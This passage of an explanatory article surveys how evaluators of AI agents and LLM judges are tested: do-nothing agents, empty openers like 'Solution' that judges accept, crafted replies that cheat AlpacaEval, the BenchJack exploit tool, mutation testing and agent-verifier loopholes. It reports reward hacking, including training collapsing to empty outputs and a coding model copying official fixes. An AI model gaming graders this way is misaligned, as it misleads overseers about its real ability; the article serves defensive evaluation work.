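A sudden change in score after a change of format also deserves investigation, whether the score rises or falls. In another of Wahi's incidents, new instructions made an agent return its correct findings as a list, which the scoring program could not read, so the agent could score zero. A large change can also be genuine, as the gain from putting the rationale first may have been. With the empty rubric, mean error fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, which looks like ordinary progress and would not have triggered an alarm set for large changes. Counting the replies that the program could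 not read would have exposed the problem immediately.

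## Experiments with submissions that contain no work

The easiest way to test an evaluator is to submit no work and check the score. This null submission can be an empty file, a constant answer or an agent that stops as soon as it starts. Nobody needs to label it, because a submission with no work in it is bad on nearly every task. An evaluator that approves everything fails this test, and so do some evaluators that reject plenty of real work.

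### The null-agent rule

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turned the idea into a rule. They are engineers at EPAM Systems, a software company, and they test how well AI models do particular business jobs. One job is to translate code written for Oracle's database system so that it runs on PostgreSQL, a free alternative. Under their rule, a metric may serve as a headline figure only if

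score of the null agent + ε ≤ score of a reference agent,

where ε is a positive margin and the reference agent makes a real attempt at the task. Nobody may tune a system to raise a metric that fails.

Two of the team's own metrics failed. One counted how much of the translated code PostgreSQL accepted. But PostgreSQL accepts a function's body without checking that the objects it refers to exist, so about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing. The agent's code had seemed to load about 6 percentage points less often than the reference translation. When the team counted only the cases where PostgreSQL had resolved the references, the gap shrank to 0.45 points, which could easily be chance.

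The other metric compared what the translated code printed with what the original printed in Oracle. It gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0, which is defensible for a single comparison because they are identical. But 11 of the first 20 pieces of code in the test set print nothing in Oracle, so an empty translation would average at least 0.55 on those 20. An empty migration beat the real agent on every headline metric the team had published up to then. The agent had no non-trivial exact matches with Oracle's behaviour on the same 20 pieces until the team's fifth fix to its prompt.

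The rule doesn't specify the size of ε, which matters when scores vary between identical runs. Grynets and colleagues have a separate rule for noise that would fit here. They report a difference as an effect only if it exceeds the sum of the two agents' ranges over repeated runs. Suppose the reference agent averages 55 but varies between 52 and 58, while the null agent always scores 50. The difference of 5 is smaller than the combined range of 6, so the reference agent has not clearly outperformed the null agent.

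When a result looks surprising, the team first rules out outages and faulty test equipment, then runs the null-agent check, and only then examines the agent. They had reason to start with outages, because they had once recorded a single outage as 109 failed translations.

### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, the forerunner of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A working agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

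The benchmark includes requests that the agent should refuse. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and decline if the ticket is non-refundable, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The evaluator checks the database and, on some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. The refusal tasks require no text, so an agent that never answers the customer passes them.

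The evaluator grades the database correctly in all these cases, but the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can apply the airline's rules and deal with a customer. A correct database is usually good evidence that it can, because producing one takes several correct steps. It is weak evidence on a refusal task, where the database is correct even if the agent does nothing.

The 38% is the share of airline tasks that an agent with no ability can pass. It does not measure how far working agents' scores are inflated, because an agent that looks up the ticket and explains the refusal has earned its pass. The GPT-4o agent passed fewer tasks than the do-nothing agent, so it must have failed some of the refusal tasks that the do-nothing agent passed. These failures make up at least 3% of all the airline tasks, and presumably happened because the agent changed something it should have left alone.

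Stricter measurement makes the do-nothing agent look better relative to working agents. To test reliability, one of τ-bench's measures counts a task only if the agent passes it on all of several attempts. A working agent's score tends to fall as the number of attempts grows, but the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38%.

In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues call for expected outcomes that an agent cannot reach by guessing or making a trivial change. To repair a refusal task, developers could also require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the right reason. But if the evaluator only searches for a required phrase, an agent can pass by outputting a large amount of text. An agent that output the entire database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the do-nothing agent.

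Another fix is to pair each request that the airline should refuse with a nearly identical one that it should grant, and to give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then fail every pair, as would one that grants everything.

The simplest change is to report separate scores for the tasks that an agent should refuse. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 38 of which should be refused, and two agents each pass 60. Agent A passes all 38 refusal tasks and 22 of the others. Agent B passes 20 refusal tasks and 40 of the others. Their overall scores are the same, so an airline couldn't tell from them that Agent A fails most of the other tasks, while Agent B completes more of them but also makes changes that the airline's rules forbid.

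WebArena was similarly weak. Some of its tasks are impossible, and its LLM judge accepted empty replies to them as correct, so an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers publish the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, included a comparable baseline, the results of a search engine.

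A do-nothing agent needs so few resources that a developer can run it on every task instead of a sample. Some of the tasks it passes may be fine, but each is worth examining to find out why an agent can pass it by doing nothing.

### Replies with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many LLM judges accept submissions that contain no work. They discovered this by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. A judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and returned yes or no. The training collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the judge kept marking them correct even though they consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

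To test the discovery, the researchers chose ten replies with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Solution" in four languages and two longer openers. They submitted each reply to every question in five sets, about 18,000 questions in all, and asked a range of judges whether it matched the reference answer, counting every acceptance as a false pass. The table shows the results alongside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary answers with human labels.

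| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Content-free replies accepted (average) | Worst combination of reply and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after retraining | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

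Llama 3 70B correctly judged more than nine in ten ordinary answers, but it also accepted four in five replies that contained no answer. Comparing its verdicts with trusted labels would not have exposed this failure, because collections of ordinary answers include few such replies. A null test, which gives the judge submissions that contain no work, is therefore worth running even when the judge has excellent validation results.

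The rates also explain why the training collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 82% of the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model training on those problems would have to solve more than 82% of them to earn more reward than it would get by submitting that phrase every time.

The newest judges in the test, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did better than GPT-4o on average, but their results varied widely between question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the replies on a set of general-knowledge questions and 28% on the competition problems. o1 accepted only 0.4% on the competition problems but 17.6% on grade-school arithmetic. A developer who tested either judge on a single set of questions could have concluded that it was sound. Both models are now well behind the best available, so their error rates are a poor guide to current judges.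 The variation is still a reason to test a current judge on the questions it will grade.

Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before answering and took a majority vote over five attempts, which helped only some of the time. The average acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, worked better. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 88% to zero on grade-school problems. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to make sense of an answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

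A judge that is given the question may accept an empty reply because it works out the answer itself and compares its own answer with the reference. That would fit Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted more empty replies on easy mathematics problems than on hard ones. But Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more on the hard ones, so there may be more than one cause.

Retraining worked best. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces a solution without starting it, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. The smaller model accepted 0.1% of the content-free replies on average and the larger one 0.8%, although none of the ten test replies was in the training data. Neither model graded real answers noticeably more harshly after retraining. The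 smaller model's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

The 20,000 fragments account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, which other researchers had trained from the same small Qwen model using only the ordinary graded answers, accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Most of the improvement therefore came with ordinary training in the task. The fragments mainly helped in the worst cases, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

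The type of judge may also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which simple patterns had a success rate of up to 78% at fooling judges that write out their verdict, while judges that only output a classification were robust to them.

### Replies built to win

Models already tended to write things like "Solution", and training made it more common without anyone designing it as an attack. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked what a constant reply could achieve if someone designed it to win.

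The experiments used AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives a model 805 instructions. For each one, a judge (a November 2023 version of GPT-4) picks the better of the model's response and another model's. The model's score is its win rate. Such judges tend to favour long responses, so the benchmark also includes a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this.

In their first, naive attempts, the researchers wrote replies containing self-praise or instructions to the judge on how to vote, and submitted the same reply to every instruction. The examples they show won less than 1% of the comparisons, so the judge passed this test.

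They then wrote a reply that imitated the format in which the judge receives its material, so the judge failed to identify where the submission ended. This reply had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix refined by an automatic search over several hundred steps raised the rate to 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%. The search used ten instructions from a public dataset, so the attack did not require seeing the benchmark's questions. The same approach scored 83.0 out of 100 on a second benchmark and 9.55 out of 10 on a third.

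The length correction, meant to stop models from winning by being long-winded, made the problem worse. Without it, the two null replies won 59.5% and 76.9% of the comparisons. Because they were short, the correction raised their win rates by another 17 and 10 points.

Zheng and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly a proof of concept. A person who read one of these replies would notice the cheat at once, but the researchers warn that an attacker could use a language model to write less conspicuous replies.

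The false-pass rate depends heavily on how hard someone searches for strings that fool the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for the most effective short strings for each judge and raised the rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound, and more realistic strings produced false-pass rates of 27.5% to 58% with judges based on Llama models and at most 23% with those based on Qwen and Gemma.

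Developers should therefore report naive and optimised null submissions separately. An evaluator that approves a naive one is unfit for ordinary use, because candidates often submit blank or truncated work without meaning to cheat. An evaluator that approves only optimised ones may still work well for candidates with no reason to attack it, so the developer has to consider who might have a reason. AlpacaEval's judge approved only optimised null submissions, while Llama 3 70B approved a naive one.

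### Automated search for exploits

Building an attack by hand takes expertise and time, and new benchmarks appear every month. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the work with a tool called BenchJack, which guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the evaluator handles material that a candidate controls. It then searches for known kinds of flaws. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and refines it to get the highest score it can without solving any tasks.

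The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation, so tampering with the benchmark beforehand would not count. These submissions do no work on the task, but they contain an attack, so they are adversarial controls rather than simple null submissions.

BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering programming, websites, desktop software and machine learning. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, the score stayed below 90%.

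Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Some benchmarks count twice in the last column because their main exploit combined two classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks whose main exploit used it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The candidate and the evaluator share an environment, so the candidate can alter the evaluation | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The candidate can find the reference solution during the test | 2 |
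| Running submitted material | The evaluator executes code or data that the candidate supplies | 2 |
| Instructions to the judge | An LLM judge treats text in the submission as instructions | 0 |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords earn credit without the right answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The evaluator checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Misplaced trust | The evaluator relies on results that the candidate could have changed | 4 |
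| Excessive permissions | The candidate has powers that the task does not require | 0 |

The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to how much they can inflate scores, because most of them affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. Dozens of single-task flaws may barely change the headline score, while one benchmark-wide flaw is enough for 100%. SWE-bench Verified, for example, could be exploited with a nine-line file because it runs its tests in an environment that the submitted fix can alter, then relies on the results.

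Wang and colleagues turned the classes into a checklist for developers, with 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, the handling of submitted material, LLM judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh covers whether developers have attacked their own benchmark before releasing it.

Inspection alone can miss many vulnerabilities. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues reviewed SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld with their own checklist and recorded no implementation vulnerabilities in any of them. BenchJack later reached nearly perfect scores on all three. The benchmarks may have changed in the meantime, but it is more likely that the reviewers missed the vulnerabilities because they were not trying to build a working attack.

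### Patching and attacking again

Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair each benchmark after the attack. The repairs almost always stopped the original exploit, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable.

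Rerunning the old exploit was thus a misleading test of the repair, because the patch was fitted to the one attack that the second agent knew about. Testing a judge on the examples used to tune it is the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original design. A patch could close the remaining gaps if the evaluator was well separated from the candidate and scored work by fixed rules. When the two shared an environment, each patch left other exploits open, and only a redesign would help.

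They then repeated the cycle on the more securely designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A single patch had already worked well on these four, so the result is weak evidence of how well repeated patching would work on a typical benchmark.

Zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger agent or a person with a new idea might find one. A patch can make the evaluator so strict that it rejects good work. An evaluator that rejected everything would be impossible to exploit, so a developer should rerun the reference solutions after each round.

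### Possible exploits and actual scores

Developers of these benchmarks can reply that an exploit shows cheating is possible but doesn't show that any published score is wrong. This is a good defence of a particular score. BenchJack had instructions to cheat and studied the source code in advance with a catalogue of flaws, whereas an agent in an ordinary evaluation is normally trying to do the task. So a benchmark on which a cheat can score 100% may still rank honest agents correctly.

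The argument is much weaker when developers train a model on the score, because training is itself a search for whatever earns reward. Zhao and colleagues' model stopped answering questions without being told to. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which a model was trained against a yes-or-no judge. Five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, though the judge was equally easy to fool, so an open loophole makes this kind of failure likely but not certain.

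The argument also does not cover failures that need no exploit. Agents crash, run out of time and lose their connection. On a τ-bench refusal task, an agent that crashed before changing anything would count as a success. Such failures can raise an honest agent's score, and they help less reliable agents more.

Some published scores have been wrong for this sort of reason. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history, and without them it would have scored about 61%. One case does not show how common this is, and finding out would require audits of real evaluation runs.

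If a candidate can score 100% without doing the task, a high score alone is not enough evidence that an agent did the task, and someone also has to examine how the agent got its score.

### A floor under the score

Passing a null test shows that an evaluator requires something, but not what it requires. For example, a check that accepts any file containing text would reject every empty submission and approve all other work, good or bad.

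A judge can do well on the null test and still grade poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest content-free replies. But its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.10, where 0 is the level expected from guessing, and it was right 55% of the time on VerifyBench.

Grynets and colleagues' rule guards against some of this because it requires a reference agent to score higher than the null agent. A metric that gives everyone the same score, whether zero or full marks, therefore fails. But the check that accepts any file with text in it would pass with the largest possible margin, since the null agent would score 0% and the reference agent 100%.

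More null submissions do not help much either, because rejecting even a thousand empty files is no evidence that an evaluator would reject other bad work, and real candidates seldom submit nothing. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, nearly all the ordinary agents' failures came from finished conversations in which the work was wrong. To find out whether an evaluator notices such errors, a tester has to submit work that is complete except for a small defect.

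## Experiments with deliberately damaged work

Mutation testing supplies such defects in bulk. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the method in 1978 as a way to test a program's tests. It has four steps:

1. Take a correct program that passes its tests.
2. Make one small change that should break it, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The changed program is a mutant.
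3. Run the tests on the mutant.
4. Undo the change, make a different one and repeat, then count how many mutants the tests rejected.

The share of mutants rejected is the mutation score. It measures the specificity of the tests on one particular kind of bad work.

Suppose a cinema charges 5 for children under 12 and 10 for everyone else.

```python
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
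    return 10

def test_ticket_price():
    ticket_price(8)
    ticket_price(30)
```

The test runs every line of the function, so its code coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) is 100%. But it never compares a price with anything, so it can fail only if the function crashes. The table shows what happens to four mutants as the test improves.

| Mutant | Original test | Test that checks the prices at 8 and 30 | Test that also checks the price at 12 |
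|---|---|---|---|
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Passes | Rejected | Rejected |
| `return 10` becomes `return 0` | Passes | Rejected | Rejected |
| `age < 12` becomes `age > 12` | Passes | Rejected | Rejected |
| `age < 12` becomes `age <= 12` | Passes | Passes | Rejected |
| **Mutation score** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

Coverage is 100% in all three columns. The mutant that survives the improved test also shows the tester that there is no check on a child who has just turned 12.

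Mutants can also help a teacher decide how much testing is enough. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, describe a system for a large programming course at the University of Illinois. The system runs a student's program and the teacher's solution on the same random inputs and compares the results. To choose the number of inputs, it makes mutants of the teacher's solution and adds inputs until every mutant has failed. For a function that checks whether three numbers are in increasing order, it needed 21 sets of inputs to expose nine mutants.

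### Mutants that change nothing

Some changes do no damage. If ages are whole numbers, changing `age < 12` to `age <= 11` leaves every ticket price the same, so no test can or should reject this mutant. Challen and Nordick give the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list, where swapping "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" makes no difference.

These equivalent mutants lower the score of even a perfect test suite. Suppose 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests reject 81. The raw score is 81%, but the tests caught 90% of the real defects. A person has to examine the 19 survivors to find this out, because no general procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant.

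The method also takes a lot of computation, since each mutant requires another run of the tests. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Google's system shows developers at most one mutant per line of code, because evaluating all of them would take too much computation.

### Code that tests run but do not check

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, reduced both problems by damaging the code more crudely. They removed the whole body of a method (a named block of code) and, if the method had to return a value, made it return a fixed one such as 0 or 1. They call a method pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass when its body is gone.

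Their example is a class that keeps a running total and reports whether it is even. The test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. Unlike the cinema test, this test contains an assertion, and it covers every line. But it still passes if the method for adding numbers does nothing, because the total then stays at 0, which is also even.

In 14 Java projects, an average of 11.4% of methods were pseudo-tested when the tests examined small units of code, and 35.5% when they ran the whole system. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 projects and found pseudo-tested methods in every one. These made up 9% of the 28,808 methods analysed, and the share in each project ranged from 1% to 46%.

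Some of these gaps were plain mistakes. One test in a widely used Java library ran a name-comparison method on a list of pairs but never checked the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair was wrong. Another test covered code that copies data to two places, but checked only that the two copies matched. With the copying code removed, both copies were empty, so they still matched. Grynets and colleagues' output metric had the same flaw, which is why it gave empty translations full marks.

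Other gaps in the tests hardly mattered. Developers from three projects went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers and thought only 30 were worth better tests. In the project with the highest share of pseudo-tested methods, an image library, 62 of the 72 inserted metadata that is not always required.

A method can have a good mutation score and still be pseudo-tested, meaning that no test fails when its whole body is removed. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found one such method for which the tests caught all 69 small mutants, but only because each mutant crashed the program. Removing the body caused no crash, and every test passed. Large and small damage can therefore reveal different gaps, and it is worth checking why a test failed on a mutant.

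### Agents that do the task and something else

The same method works on verifiers for AI agents. The verifier takes the place of the tests, and the correct work is a run, the series of actions that completes a task. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) audited two benchmarks this way. AppWorld simulates everyday apps that an agent controls through program calls, and WorkArena sets office tasks in a web browser. Abrich took the benchmarks' reference solutions for 48 AppWorld tasks and 39 WorkArena tasks, made one hand-written edit at a time, and carried out the edited runs through the benchmarks' normal actions.

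Some edits left the requested work missing or wrong. The edited run might end in a claim of success with no work done, omit the last step, leave a form unsubmitted or contain a wrong value. Other edits left the task completed but added a change nobody had requested, by repeating the last action in AppWorld or filling in an extra field in WorkArena. In a software specification, the first kind would violate a postcondition, which states what must be true afterwards, and the second would violate a frame condition, which states what must stay the same.

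To screen out equivalent mutants, Abrich inspected the resulting data before calling the verifier. In AppWorld, this end-state check compared how many database rows the edited run and the correct run had added, changed or removed. In WorkArena's extra-field experiment, it checked every requested field and the extra one in the saved record. A pass from the verifier counted as a confirmed false pass only if the end-state check showed the wrong effect.

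Abrich also gave verifiers runs that correctly completed a different task from the one being checked. In the hardest of these tests, the two tasks differed in a single detail, such as the amount or recipient of a payment.

| Submission | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 of 168 rejected | 84 of 93 rejected, 9 harmless |
| Unrequested change | 9 of 48 rejected, 6 false passes, 33 unconfirmed | 36 of 36 false passes |
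| Correct run of a nearly identical task | 43 of 43 rejected | 75 of 75 rejected |

None of the planted omissions or wrong values produced a confirmed false pass. The nine harmless omissions were equivalent mutants, because the form contained the requested value by default. The 33 unconfirmed passes probably were too, since repeating the action wrote nothing more to the database. But the end-state check only counted rows, so it could not rule out a wrong value.

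The six false passes in AppWorld came from two task templates, with three variants each. In one, the agent must request payment from each coworker who still owes a share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests, and the edited run sent one of them twice. AppWorld's tests match each new request to an expected share by its recipient, so the duplicate matches the same share as the original. The tests never count the requests. In the other template, the edited run added the same song to a queue twice.

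Adding one assertion to each template fixed this. The dinner assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money, and the queue assertion requires the number of songs to grow by exactly the number requested. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for, and neither version of the tests detected it.

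WorkArena checks for unrequested changes, but the evidence can be lost before the verifier runs. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, usually without the flag. When Abrich called the verifier only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been changed.

The software that runs WorkArena normally calls the verifier after every step, so Abrich repeated the test, calling the verifier after each field. The verifier then caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and all 4 that filled a drop-down menu last. It still gave full marks to all 8 runs that filled a text or reference field last. This is probably because a browser reports a change in such a field only when the user leaves it, which in these runs happened on submission. A repaired verifier that kept the flag outside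 the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

Three published reinforcement learning methods train agents on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task. The methods base rewards only on the test verdicts, so an agent that sent the duplicate would get the full reward. It is less clear whether agents would exploit this. Of 249 older agent runs that created payment requests on other AppWorld tasks, 29 repeated the same call, but all 29 failed the tests for one reason or another.

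Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between missing work and unrequested changes partly reflects where Abrich looked. The counts are not failure rates either. Variants of a template nearly always got the same verdict, so the six duplicates amount to about two findings, and the 36 form runs cover only 12 fields on two kinds of form. Another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result. Repeating the last action was also the only unrequested change that Abrich tried in AppWorld. (Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking the effects of automated actions, but has published the code and evidence.)

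Abrich describes a similar finding by Sun, who altered the final data of correct runs on three agent benchmarks. The official evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task. Developers seem to give more thought to checking that an agent did the task than to checking that it left everything else alone.

### A check that nothing fails

Testers can also check their own test suite with deliberately damaged work before relying on it. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) needed a reliable hidden test suite to measure how often an LLM judge approves faulty code. To check the suite, Gozel wrote 16 broken programs with defects such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and boundary mistakes. The suite rejected 15 of them.

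The sixteenth program sorted the user's original list, which it should have left unchanged. One check targeted this defect, but it used a list that was already in order, so sorting changed nothing. The same check passed every program Gozel ran, correct or broken. The task's specification also didn't require programs to leave the list unchanged, so the sixteenth program was arguably not broken.

A check that never fails still raises scores. If a suite has three checks and one always passes, a program that fails one of the other two scores 67% instead of 50%. In one of Gozel's experiments, removing the useless check lowered the average score of the generated programs from 0.68 to 0.52. The number of checks in a suite is therefore a poor measure of its strength. Gozel suggests counting only checks that at least one known-bad program fails after passing all the visible tests. Of the 13 hidden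 checks, 12 met this criterion.

### Twenty-five thousand mutants

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used mutants on a much larger scale to test formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what a program must do. Proof-checking software can establish whether code satisfies them for every permitted input. The researchers wrote specifications for bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A specification that is too weak would accept wrong code, so they made 25,457 mutants of the correct code and checked each against its specification. The software rejected 25,163 and accepted 211. The other 83 apparently got no verdict, since the published rejection rate of 99.17% leaves them out.

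Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject at least 80% of its mutants. They did not require 100% because a mutant may change a value that the specification deliberately leaves open, and a specification strict enough to reject that mutant would also reject other correct ways of writing the fix. Any specification that failed a check went back for revision, so the high overall rejection rate describes finished specifications.

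Mutants of this kind alter only the code that the specification describes, so they cannot reveal behaviour that the specification leaves out. This limitation mattered when Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications. A panel of LLM auditors found that 3.9% of these specifications would accept a faulty version of the code they described, but 42.5% did not cover everything the bug report required. A high mutation score would not have revealed most of these omissions.

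### Whether LLM judges notice the damage

If a judge lowers its score after an edit, it may have detected the damage, or it may be sensitive to any change at all. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool that measures both. Directional edits should lower the score, for example by adding to the question a requirement that the existing answer does not meet. Invariant edits, such as rewording the judge's instructions or reordering its rubric, should leave the score unchanged. The tool also runs the judge several times on unedited items to measure how much its verdicts vary by chance.

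An evaluator that approves everything would pass every invariant test and fail every directional one, so good results on one kind of test are meaningless without good results on the other. The table shows results for three judges on two datasets, mathematics answers from GSM8K and a set of chatbot conversations. The results are given as ranges because two models were used to write the edits.

| Dataset and judge | Accuracy on unedited items | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Damage detected |
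|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |
| Conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
| Conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 12% | 65–69% |
| Conversations, Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |

On mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost always right about ordinary answers but missed between a third and a half of the planted damage. Both results can be true if few ordinary answers contain subtle errors. The detection rates may slightly understate the judges' ability, because the edits were checked by another model and some may not have made the answer wrong.

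Stable verdicts did not show that a judge could detect damage. Gemma 3 4B gave the most stable verdicts on the conversations but was the worst at detecting damage. In a third dataset, where judges chose the better of two answers, its verdict changed less than 1% of the time when the answers were unchanged, but 14 to 16% of the time after harmless edits.

An average can hide a type of error that a judge never detects. In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as the judge, never detected violations of a required format, although it was much better at noticing unmet requirements. Reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% for unedited repeats, and one answer's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10.

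### Planted failures in research agents' work

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) looks for such blind spots in judges of research agents that search the web and write long reports. The researchers took runs by capable agents and used a model to insert one failure at a chosen step or passage, leaving the rest unchanged. Two human annotators confirmed that the failure was present in the altered version and absent from the original, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.86.

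This produced 472 pairs. Fourteen judges scored the two versions of each pair separately, and a judge counted as detecting the failure if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the judges with the best overall result in at least one of the three areas, along with Claude Opus 4.7. The number of pairs in each row is inferred from the published percentages.

| Type of failure | Pairs | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
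|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: analysis | 40 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning: structure | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 20.7% |
| Reasoning: faithfulness | 71 | 38.0% | 19.7% | 21.1% |
| Tool use: structure | 11 | 36.4% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 67 | 28.4% | 59.7% | 49.3% |
| Tool use: groundedness | 54 | 24.1% | 46.3% | 51.9% |
| Report: relevance | 58 | 43.1% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
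| Report: faithfulness | 83 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 37.3% |
| Report: expression | 30 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Report: synthesis | 29 | 65.5% | 55.2% | 48.3% |

The best overall rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Ties counted as misses, so a rate below 50% does not mean a judge did worse than guessing. A judge that gave every run 8 out of 10 would detect nothing, which may be why two judges scored zero on all the reasoning failures.

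No judge was best at everything. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, was the best at noticing bad reasoning but much weaker on tool use, where Claude Opus 4.7 did well. Some rows contain few pairs, so small differences in them mean little. All the judges predate the current generation, and newer ones may do better.

Judges detected most failures more easily when they were given less of the work. When GPT-5.4 scored individual steps or passages instead of the whole run or report, its detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% for reports. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers knew where the damage was. Somebody using it on new work would have to score every step and handle false alarms on the good ones. Judges also needed the full context to detect some failures, such as a report that drifted off topic.

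A judge can also read the defective code and approve it. In Gozel's main experiment, an automatic search kept the programs that scored best with visible tests and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The programs had to merge overlapping or touching intervals, but the winning program also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge gave it a perfect score and quoted the faulty condition as evidence that it was correct.

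When Gozel asked the judge to write the program itself, it succeeded once in three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times. When Haiku was the judge in the search, only 4 of 96 programs got high scores while failing the hidden tests, compared with 90 and 93 in two runs with the larger model.

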